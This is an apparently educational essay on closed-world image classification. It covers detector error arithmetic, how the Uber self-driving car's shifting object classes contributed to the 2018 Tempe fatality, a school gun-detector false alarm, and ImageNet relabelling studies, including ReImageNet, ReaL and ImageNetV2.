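A detector with an FPR@95 of 65% accepts 95% of images from listed classes and 65% of images from unlisted ones. If 100 of 1,000 images are from unlisted classes, it accepts 65 of them and 855 of the other 900, so unlisted-class images make up 7% of the 920 accepted. If 500 are from unlisted classes, it accepts 325 of them and 475 of the others, and the share rises to 41%.

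| Unlisted share of the input | Unlisted share of accepted images, FPR@95 of 65% | The same, FPR@95 of 16.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |

Without a detector, the shares would be 1%, 10% and 50%, so a detector with an FPR@95 of 65% helps rather little. It also rejects images that the classifier might have labelled correctly. In the example with 100 unlisted-class images, 45 of the 80 images it rejects show a listed class.

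The error rate and the 95% are fixed in the table, but both vary in use. The 65% applies to unlisted objects as hard to reject as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the keyboards and coffee cups shown to a plant-disease app might be much easier. The 95% comes from a threshold set on validation images, so the detector may reject many more listed objects if they look different where it is used. No benchmark can supply π, so someone has to estimate it by sampling the images that actually arrive and counting.

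## The 2018 Tempe crash and a fixed list of road objects

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's software sorted road objects into a short fixed list of classes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her class and never labelled her a pedestrian.

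The classifier in the Uber car was one part of a system that detected objects, tracked them and predicted where they would go. Its label determined how the software predicted an object's movement, so a wrong label could lead to a wrong prediction, whereas a wrong label on an ImageNet photograph only lowers the accuracy score.

### From a detected object to a predicted path

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. The software handled each object in five steps.

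1. Detection: the sensors registered that something was there.
2. Tracking: the software recorded the object's successive positions and calculated its speed and heading.
3. Classification: it labelled the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object.
4. Prediction: it gave the object a goal typical of its class and combined this with the recorded positions to generate possible paths. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane.
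5. Planning: if a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car slowed down or steered away.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, when an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class, as if the object had only just appeared. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

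The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Its design did not account for pedestrians intending to jaywalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross the road, but only from the person's observed velocity, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar detected Herzberg, who had started crossing from the median on the left.

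| Seconds before impact | Class | Stored track | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | None; lidar treats the object as new | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Discarded | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept since 4.2 | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Discarded at each switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
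| 2.6 | Bicycle | Discarded | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept since 2.6 | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Discarded | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Discarded | Along the car's own lane, in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The software then detected an emergency, but it still wrongly predicted that she was a bicycle travelling along the car's lane, when she was crossing it.

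The car did not brake, because the design suppressed braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. After that second, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, which happened at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly by then, mostly because of a right turn the software had already planned.

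The resets mattered because a velocity requires at least two positions:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

After a reset, the software has only one position for the object, so it cannot calculate a velocity. Predicting that the object will stay where it is is then equivalent to setting v to zero.

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of the path the car could have predicted from the positions it discarded. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the curb, judging by the lane widths. She had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second, a brisk walk. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she would enter the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. The car's log first recorded her partly in its lane at 1.5 seconds.

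The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 140 feet, even within the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could increase. This calculation ignores sensor noise, but it leaves a large margin of about 100 feet.

### What the class list explains

Herzberg belonged to a listed class, "pedestrian", unlike a Denison barb shown to an ImageNet classifier, which has no class for it. The closed-world assumption is a problem here mainly because it allows only one label per object. A person pushing a bicycle has features of two listed classes, which may be why the label kept changing, but the NTSB does not establish the reason. At one point it attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk, but in its description of the software, only the pedestrian's goal depends on crosswalks. Elsewhere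 it calls object identification a challenging task for any automated driving system.

Besides causing resets, the class list affected the predictions through the goal attached to each label. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle" while Herzberg walked about six feet sideways, yet the predicted path remained along the left lane because the goal was wrong. Even the correct label, "pedestrian", would have left the software without a goal for her, though it could then have used her velocity.

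The more serious omission was in the list of goals. *AI in Open Worlds*, a lecture by the computer scientist Dietterich (2024), distinguishes the "known universe", everything the designers know about, from the "modeled universe", everything the system can represent. He gives the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board, as an example of a new object for automated cars. Jaywalking, by contrast, was familiar to Uber. The company used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In Dietterich's terms, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was in the known universe but not in the modeled one.

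Discarding the track when the class changed was a separate decision from the choice of classes. A system with the same classes could have kept the old positions, and Uber's later software did. The classifier could also reject an object by labelling it "other", which is roughly what rejection scores are meant to let ImageNet classifiers do. In this crash the rejection made matters worse, because the rest of the software treated an unknown object as stationary.

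### The probable cause and the braking that did not happen

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". According to records, her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

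The statement of probable cause lists Uber's failings as contributing factors: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and no adequate measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributes all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement does not mention the class list, but a separate finding was that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

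The Board separately concluded that suppressing the braking increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of the impact.

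By a rough calculation, the software's limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more in this crash than the delay alone. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked immediately within the software's limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because braking would have built up slowly. With the same maximum braking but the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

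The Volvo had its own collision-warning and emergency-braking systems. Uber switched them off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With no response from the driver, the car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the true success rate might be lower. In independent track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, however, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

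Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. A better classifier might have prevented this collision, but the car would still have depended on one poorly supervised person to catch other errors.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

One design reply is to make collision avoidance independent of the class list. The software groups neighbouring lidar points into an object and records the space it occupies. In the next scan it matches the object by position and shape, whatever its label, and calculates its velocity from the change in position. It then extrapolates:

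x(t + τ) = x(t) + v · τ

The car slows down if the object is predicted to enter or remain in the space the car is about to drive through. Knowing the object's class can still improve the prediction, but the system keeps its record of the object's motion even if it loses the class.

The Uber software already had a weak form of class-independent detection. It treated an unknown object as an obstacle if the object was directly in the car's path, and 1.5 seconds before impact it planned a path around one. The plan failed because the software had used the object's position but not its movement. Class-independent detection would have helped Herzberg only if the software had also tracked objects' movement regardless of their class.

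After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The new software still uses an object's class to choose its possible goals. Uber ran the crash data through it and reported that it would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and prevented the collision. This is the company's own simulation, and NTSB investigators note that the software included other changes. Since the new version classified her correctly, the result does not show how well it would have performed if it had misclassified her.

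The main argument against braking for any obstacle is that a system that responds to every solid-looking shape may brake for a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber suppressed braking for this reason. It reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which is weak evidence for faster roads. Geometry also gives little warning that a person standing at the curb may step out, because their velocity is zero until they do. Recognizing the object as a person helps in that case.

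Cars can also hit objects that any list would include. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford cars in the hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. A missing class is unlikely to explain either crash, because stopped cars are very common road objects.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

The outcome of a false alarm at a school in 2025 also depended on what happened after the detection. On 20 October, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns flagged a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who had been eating from a bag of Doritos. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But the principal reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first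 patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The student told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. The school system's spokesperson initially said that the principal had not known about the cancellation.

Omnilert, the vendor, told the newspaper that its own reviewers had also taken the object for a gun, and blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it. In a statement to CNN, which KVIA carried, the company expressed regret but said that "the process functioned as intended". That fairly describes the review that cancelled the alert within two minutes, but it leaves out the police response seventeen minutes later.

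## ImageNet photographs that show several listed objects

A person pushing a bicycle fits two of the classes on Uber's list. Similarly, about a third of ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation photographs fit two or more of its thousand classes, according to ReImageNet, a new set of labels that Volkov and colleagues made for all of them. But ImageNet-1k gives each photograph only one reference label. One photograph labelled "barbershop" also shows a television, a vase, a wall clock, a digital clock and a typewriter keyboard, which are all listed classes. Top-1 accuracy counts a classifier wrong for naming any of these five, even though each is correct.

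### Seven annotators and a rule that changed

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators instead of hiring crowd workers. The seven were aged 16 to 50 and came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece and Latvia. They included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but no wildlife experts.

Nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, so each annotator worked on one group of related classes at a time. The 97 groups had a median of seven classes. Before labelling, the annotator looked through the images of each class, wrote a working definition and replaced the class name if it was misleading. For instance, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" nominally covers spikes of grain, but most of its pictures show corn.

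For each photograph, a detection program proposed five boxes around possible objects, and OpenCLIP supplied its 20 highest-scoring classes with example pictures. An annotator drew a box around each listed object and gave it one or more classes. For difficult species, annotators consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified wildlife photographs. A reverse image search traced one photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and its new label is "sidewinder", a species that looks nearly identical.

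The first rule was to label every listed object in the picture. It broke down on objects a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock in a photograph of a fountain, which annotators could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the context. The number of labels then depended on how hard each annotator had looked. Partway through, Volkov and colleagues changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice at once. They also introduced marks for special cases such as toys, drawings and reflections. (The television in the barbershop appears only in a mirror.)

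The images are now being checked a second time against the final rules, with suggestions from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues expect only minor refinements, but an earlier trial, reported by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gives some reason for doubt. It used a first version of the labels, which covered 625 classes. The annotators rechecked the images whose original label they had rejected, with anonymous suggestions that included one from GPT-4o. On 52% of the images with a single new label, GPT-4o had given a different listed class, and on half of those the annotators now judged their own correction completely wrong. They therefore rejected at least a quarter of their single-label corrections, although the suggestions may have influenced them.

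### What the 12% contains

ReImageNet sorts the validation images by how many listed classes they show and whether the original label is one of them:

| Listed classes in the image | Original label valid | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| Total | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

The 6,036 wrong labels are 12.1% of the images, published as "about 12%". They include the labels of 1,886 images (3.8%) that show no listed class, for which any label from the list would be wrong. The other 4,150 images (8.3%) show at least one listed class but are labelled as a class they do not show. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

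The 3.8% figure is probably too high, since Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed only 655 images with no listed object when they rechecked the candidates. The 12% figure doesn't fall by the same amount, because an image can contain a listed object and still have the wrong label.

Not all of the 16,666 multi-label images (33.3%) show several objects. In 912 of them, the annotators drew a single box and gave it several labels because ImageNet's classes overlap. Every agaric is a mushroom, for example, and both are classes. Other pairs are a part and its whole, such as "space bar" and "computer keyboard", or near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

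The classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" became near-synonyms by accident. As Kisel and colleagues explain in *Flaws of ImageNet*, WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires, but both classes ended up with pictures of sunglasses, so no classifier could use what the pictures show to tell them apart. ReImageNet handles each kind of overlap differently. When one class includes another, annotators give the most specific class and the software adds the broader one. They label a part and its whole separately, and the scoring treats near-synonyms as interchangeable.

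### Why earlier counts were lower

Earlier projects found fewer multi-label images. The best-known set of new labels is ReaL ("reassessed labels"), which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues published in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Teams led by Shankar and by Tsipras each published another set that year, and Northcutt and colleagues followed in 2021.

| Labels | Multi-label images | Share | How the project found additional labels |
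|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 597 of 5,440 | 11.0% | Crowd workers checked images that an algorithm had flagged as possible label errors |
| ReaL | 7,443 of 50,000 | 14.9% | Raters judged the suggestions of six models |
| Shankar and colleagues | 3,657 of 20,000 | 18.3% | Experts reviewed the predictions of 72 models |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 2,156 of 10,000 | 21.6% | Crowd workers judged the top five classes of ten models |
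| ReImageNet | 16,666 of 50,000 | 33.3% | Trained annotators searched each image, with suggestions |

The 11.0% covers only the flagged images, so it can't be applied to the whole validation set. ReaL's 14.9% is an underestimate because Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review whenever all six models agreed with it, which left 25,111 images unexamined. Six models can agree on "pier" even when a canoe lies in front of it. About 29% of the 24,889 images that people examined had several labels, but that rate is probably too high for the whole set because people saw only images on which at least one model had disagreed with the original label.

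In the four earlier projects, people mostly judged labels that models had suggested, so an object that no model suggested stayed unlabelled. Tsipras and colleagues also asked for one label per distinct object, so an agaric counted once. ReImageNet's annotators could add anything they saw, and early in the project they were supposed to add everything. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to that rule. The 33.3% figure combines labels made under both rules, and it may fall as the second pass continues. The correct rate depends on how small or obscure an object is allowed to be and still count.

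### Two objects competing for one total

Because softmax values sum to one, a second object takes its share from the first. The alternative is to turn each logit into a separate score with the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This score depends on no other logit. For a classifier with the classes canoe, pier and fountain:

| Image | Logits | Softmax values | Sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|---|
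| Canoe alone | 3, −3, −4 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.953, 0.047, 0.018 |
| Canoe at a pier | 3, 3, −4 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.000 | 0.953, 0.953, 0.018 |
| Something else | −4, −3, −4 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0.018, 0.047, 0.018 |

When the picture also shows a pier, the canoe's softmax value falls by half, although its logit is unchanged and its sigmoid score stays at 0.953. The sigmoid scores can also all be low at once, as in the last row.

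The labels also make classes compete during training. For each class, the derivative of the softmax loss with respect to the logit is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others. If the photograph of the canoe at the pier is labeled "pier" and the model gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5, the derivative is −0.5 for the pier and +0.5 for the canoe. Training therefore raises the pier's logit and lowers the canoe's, even though the photograph clearly shows a canoe.

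Over many similar photographs, the average loss is lowest when the softmax values equal the shares of the labels. If 80% of the photographs of canoes at piers are labeled "pier" and 20% are labeled "canoe", the best values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier predicts "pier" every time. Its top-1 accuracy on these photographs is 80%, whereas a random choice between the two objects would get 50%. The classifier gains the extra 30 points by learning which object is usually labeled, not by recognizing the objects better.

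Sigmoid scores don't solve this problem if each training image has only one label. The sigmoid loss then counts the canoe as absent from a picture labelled "pier", and the scores that minimize it are again 0.8 and 0.2. A network learns to score both objects near 1 only if the training labels list both.

Beyer and colleagues nevertheless found a small benefit from changing the loss. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 270 passes through the data rose from 76.9% to 77.8% on the original labels and from 82.9% to 83.9% on ReaL. When they also removed the roughly 10% of training images whose label disagreed with another model's prediction, the two figures rose to 78.2% and 84.3%.

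### How a classifier can beat a perfect recogniser

Imagine a recogniser that identifies every listed object without error but doesn't know which one the label names. If two-thirds of the images have one valid label and a third have two, and it picks between the two at random, its expected top-1 accuracy is

2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 0.833

The actual validation set is harder because nearly half of the multi-label images have three or more labels, and some original labels are wrong. Based on ReImageNet's counts, a classifier that picked at random from each image's valid labels would match the original label on roughly 72% of the 48,114 images that show a listed class. EVA-02 matched it on 91.3%.

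A random pick is a weak standard, however, because a sensible recogniser would name the main object. Tsipras and colleagues asked crowd workers to identify the main object in 2,156 multi-object images, and in 650 of them most workers chose an object other than the labelled one. A recogniser that always named the main object would thus score about 70% on such images, and the formula above would give 2/3 + 1/3 · 0.70, or 90%. The best classifiers score close to this, so we can't tell from overall accuracy whether they have learned anything about the labels beyond a preference for main objects.

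The 650 images are a better test because their ImageNet label is not the main object. Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers still predicted the label much more often than they would by choosing at random among the objects in the image. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often contain a more prominent military uniform, but pictures labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube. A classifier that detects both is therefore more likely to match the label if it answers "pickelhaube", even when the uniform is more prominent.

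Beyer and colleagues made a similar comparison class by class. More than three-quarters of the "desktop computer" images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a random choice among the valid labels would match the original 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time. For "convertible" the figures were 73.0% and 97.6%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the leading models were overfitting to biases in the labels. This comparison is less decisive than the one using the 650 images, because a convertible is usually a more obvious subject than its wheels, and a model could favor it for that reason.

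ReImageNet's published figures imply that EVA-02 repeated the original label on at least about a third of the images where that label is wrong. It matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images. Where the original label is valid, it gave a valid label 42,570 times, so at most 42,570 of the matches were on those images. The remaining matches, at least 1,370 or so, must be among the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong. The new annotators may be mistaken in some of these cases and EVA-02 right, but a network trained on tigers labelled "tiger cat" will tend to give other tigers that label too.

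### Scores under the new labels

Multi-label accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label. With Lᵢ for the set of labels of image i and ŷᵢ for the predicted class,

multi-label accuracy = (number of images with ŷᵢ ∈ Lᵢ) / n

Volkov and colleagues left out the images with no listed class and accepted near-synonyms. The changes differ greatly by type of model:

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change, points |
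|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |

EVA-02's net gain is about 24 images, but this small number hides much larger changes in both directions. In the 625-class study, 5.8% of the images were ones that EVA-02 got right only under the old labels, and 5.7% were ones it got right only under the new labels. (That study counted any answer as right if the image showed no listed class.)

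Accepting additional valid labels helps supervised classifiers little, most likely because they had already learned which valid label to give. A multimodal language model is more likely to name a valid object that the original label leaves out. The model suggestions given to annotators may also have favoured models similar to those that made them. GPT-5.4 still trails EVA-02 by 13.7 points on the new labels, down from 18.8 on the original ones.

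EVA-02 may also be close to the limit of what these labels can measure. The original labels, treated as a classifier's predictions, are valid on 43,964 of the 48,114 images, or 91.4%, the same score as EVA-02. Two classifiers had already scored higher than the original labels on ReaL by 2020.

Other studies also found that scoring against a single label overstates the number of errors. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on multi-object images than on single-object ones, and that the difference nearly disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the image. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) examined 962 models and found that missing labels explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

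The size of the correction depends on who made the labels. EVA-02's multi-label accuracy is 84.7% with the labels of Tsipras and colleagues, 91.4% with ReaL and 96.3% with the labels of Shankar and colleagues. Almost all of this 12-point spread comes from the labels. The three projects labelled different numbers of images, but with ReImageNet's labels, EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on each of the three sets. A claim that the best models exceed 95% multi-label accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the label set.

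### Is accepting any valid label too lenient?

A classifier that names the pier but misses the canoe is still scored as correct, so each additional label gives it another way to be right. If this made the test much easier, accuracy should rise with the number of labels, but it barely does. EVA-02 scored 91.5% on images with one label, 90.7% with two and 92.3% with six or more. Volkov and colleagues point out that images with many labels tend to be complex scenes full of small objects. This extra difficulty may cancel out the extra chances, so the flat trend doesn't fully answer the objection that more labels make the test easier.

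Stricter scoring gives much lower figures. On the multi-label images, EVA-02 named the object with the largest bounding box only 58.8% of the time, although size is a crude guide to importance. Annotators also marked the objects that a person notices immediately. On 323 multi-label images where all such objects share one label, EVA-02 gave that label 74.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 comes closer to people's choice of the main object.

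Beyer and colleagues considered another strict test, in which a model's second and third choices must also be valid labels. Those choices were right much less often than the first, though far more often than chance. Models with better first choices also had better later ones, so they kept the lenient measure.

Volkov and colleagues also tested objects separately. They cut out every box, which gave 96,051 tight crops, each covering a third of its picture on average. For a second set, they expanded each box that overlapped no other until it would have met another box. The resulting 38,628 crops each contain exactly one annotated object and cover 82% of the picture on average.

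| Model | Whole image, any valid label | Expanded crops | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 4 (multimodal language model) | 75.4% | 65.8% | 59.7% |

Each expanded crop again shows only one listed class, as far as the annotations are complete. EVA-02's accuracy falls 13.6 points on these crops, to 77.8%, and SigLIP2-g overtakes it. But 77.8% isn't EVA-02's true accuracy, because many crops show background objects that a classifier of whole photographs rarely has to name. A tight crop also looks unlike the photographs EVA-02 trained on, so cropping removes a closed-world problem but introduces an i.i.d. one. Still, EVA-02 loses 33.5 points on tight crops, about twice as many as SigLIP2-g, which suggests that EVA-02 relies heavily on the rest of the scene.

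### Multimodal language models and the return of the fixed list

GPT-5.4 responds in text to a question about a picture, and its answer need not be one of ImageNet's thousand class names. To calculate its accuracy, a tester has to match the text to a listed class, so even if the model doesn't rely on the closed-world assumption, its score still does.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the 31,250 validation images of their 625 classes. In one task the prompt contained all 1,000 class names and asked for one of them. Models sometimes ignored the instruction, and the tester could either mark an answer outside the list wrong or replace it with the most similar class name. In another task the model named the main object freely, and the tester mapped every answer to a class name. To measure similarity, they used a text encoder, a program that turns words into a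 list of numbers. These are the results on the original labels:

| Model | Answers outside the list | List given, outside answers wrong | List given, outside answers mapped | Free answers, all mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

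LLaVA-OneVision scores 21 points below InternVL3.5 in one column and 3 points above it in another. Scores also depend on the encoder. The same free answers from Qwen3-VL scored 57.7% with an older encoder and 68.7% with a newer one that also averaged several phrasings of each class name. This 11-point difference is larger than Qwen3-VL's gain from the corrected labels. Kisel and colleagues chose each model's encoder by its accuracy on these same images, so the best figures are probably a little too high.

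A shorter list of classes makes the task far easier. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing among the original label and three random classes, 90.7% when the three were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the label, and 74.7% when choosing among all 1,000 classes. A multiple-choice score therefore isn't comparable to an ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

The grouping of images also affected the score. GPT-4o scored 75.8% when each request contained ten images from mixed classes and 86.0% when all ten came from the same class, because it tended to give the whole group one label. Its answer for an image therefore depended on the other images in the request, although testers usually assume that each answer depends only on its own image.

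Kisel and colleagues argue that much of the reported weakness of multimodal language models comes from bad labels and poor scoring methods. Their experiments support this for the lower scores, such as LLaVA-OneVision's 43.4%. But on the full validation set, EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 still differ by nearly 14 points after relabelling. Some of that gap may come from the way Volkov and colleagues mapped GPT-5.4's free answers to ImageNet classes.

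Mapping can also discard useful information. GPT-4o gave a name outside the list for 4.0% of the images with one listed class and 16.4% of those with none. In one photograph of a breakwater, it named a seagull, which is not an ImageNet-1k class, while the annotators had labelled the bird as an albatross, which is one. A scorer that accepts only listed names must mark "seagull" wrong or convert it to a listed name, even when the picture shows a seagull.

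## A second ImageNet test set built by the same recipe

Correcting the labels on existing ImageNet photographs doesn't show whether a classifier would do as well on new photographs from the same distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by repeating the procedure that had produced the validation set. Classifiers' top-1 accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, ImageNetV2, than on the original. Researchers have since offered three main explanations: the new photographs are slightly harder, repeating the procedure introduced a statistical bias, or more of the new photographs show several objects.

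### Copying the procedure

ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also used, and kept only pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check the pictures in grids of 48, in nearly the same way as for ImageNet.

An image's selection frequency for a class is the share of workers who select it for that class. At least ten workers saw each image, so most measured values are multiples of 0.1. Every grid also contained images from the original validation set, so Recht and colleagues could measure selection frequency the same way for old and new images.

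They then matched the selection frequencies of the two sets class by class. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to come from that range. Finally, they reviewed the new images by hand and removed those with wrong labels.

### The fall in accuracy

The models fell by similar amounts and kept nearly the same order:

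| Model | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Fall, points | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 to 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 to 64 |

An accuracy of 72.2% on 10,000 images has a margin of error of 0.9 points, so chance cannot explain these drops. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

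Recht and colleagues found that each additional point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2. If developers had fitted their models to the old test images over the years, newer models should have gained less on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse of the test set could have inflated every model's original score by roughly the same amount, which this comparison would miss. But they think a difference between the two sets of images is the more likely cause of the lower scores on ImageNetV2.

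### Slightly harder images

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of images matters. One contained only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other contained the ten most frequently selected images of each class.

| Test set | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in top-1 accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
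| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The three sets come from the same source and went through a manual check, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That gap is about as large as the spread in accuracy among the convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models tuned to match it. Users' photographs are not filtered this way, so accuracy measured on any of the three sets may be a poor guide to accuracy on those photographs.

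Images that fewer workers select are evidently harder for classifiers. But this alone doesn't explain the lower accuracy on ImageNetV2. The original images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, which is lower than ImageNetV2's, so by this measure ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier.

The new images also seem to be harder for classifiers than for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five trained humans and found that, on 590 classes of objects, human accuracy was 4 points above the best model's on ImageNet and 11 points above it on ImageNetV2. Later models may have narrowed the lead.

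### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the puzzle to noise in the selection frequencies. An image's true selection frequency is the share of a very large number of workers who would select it, and the share among ten workers is only an estimate of that. Images with the same estimate can have quite different true frequencies on average if they come from different pools.

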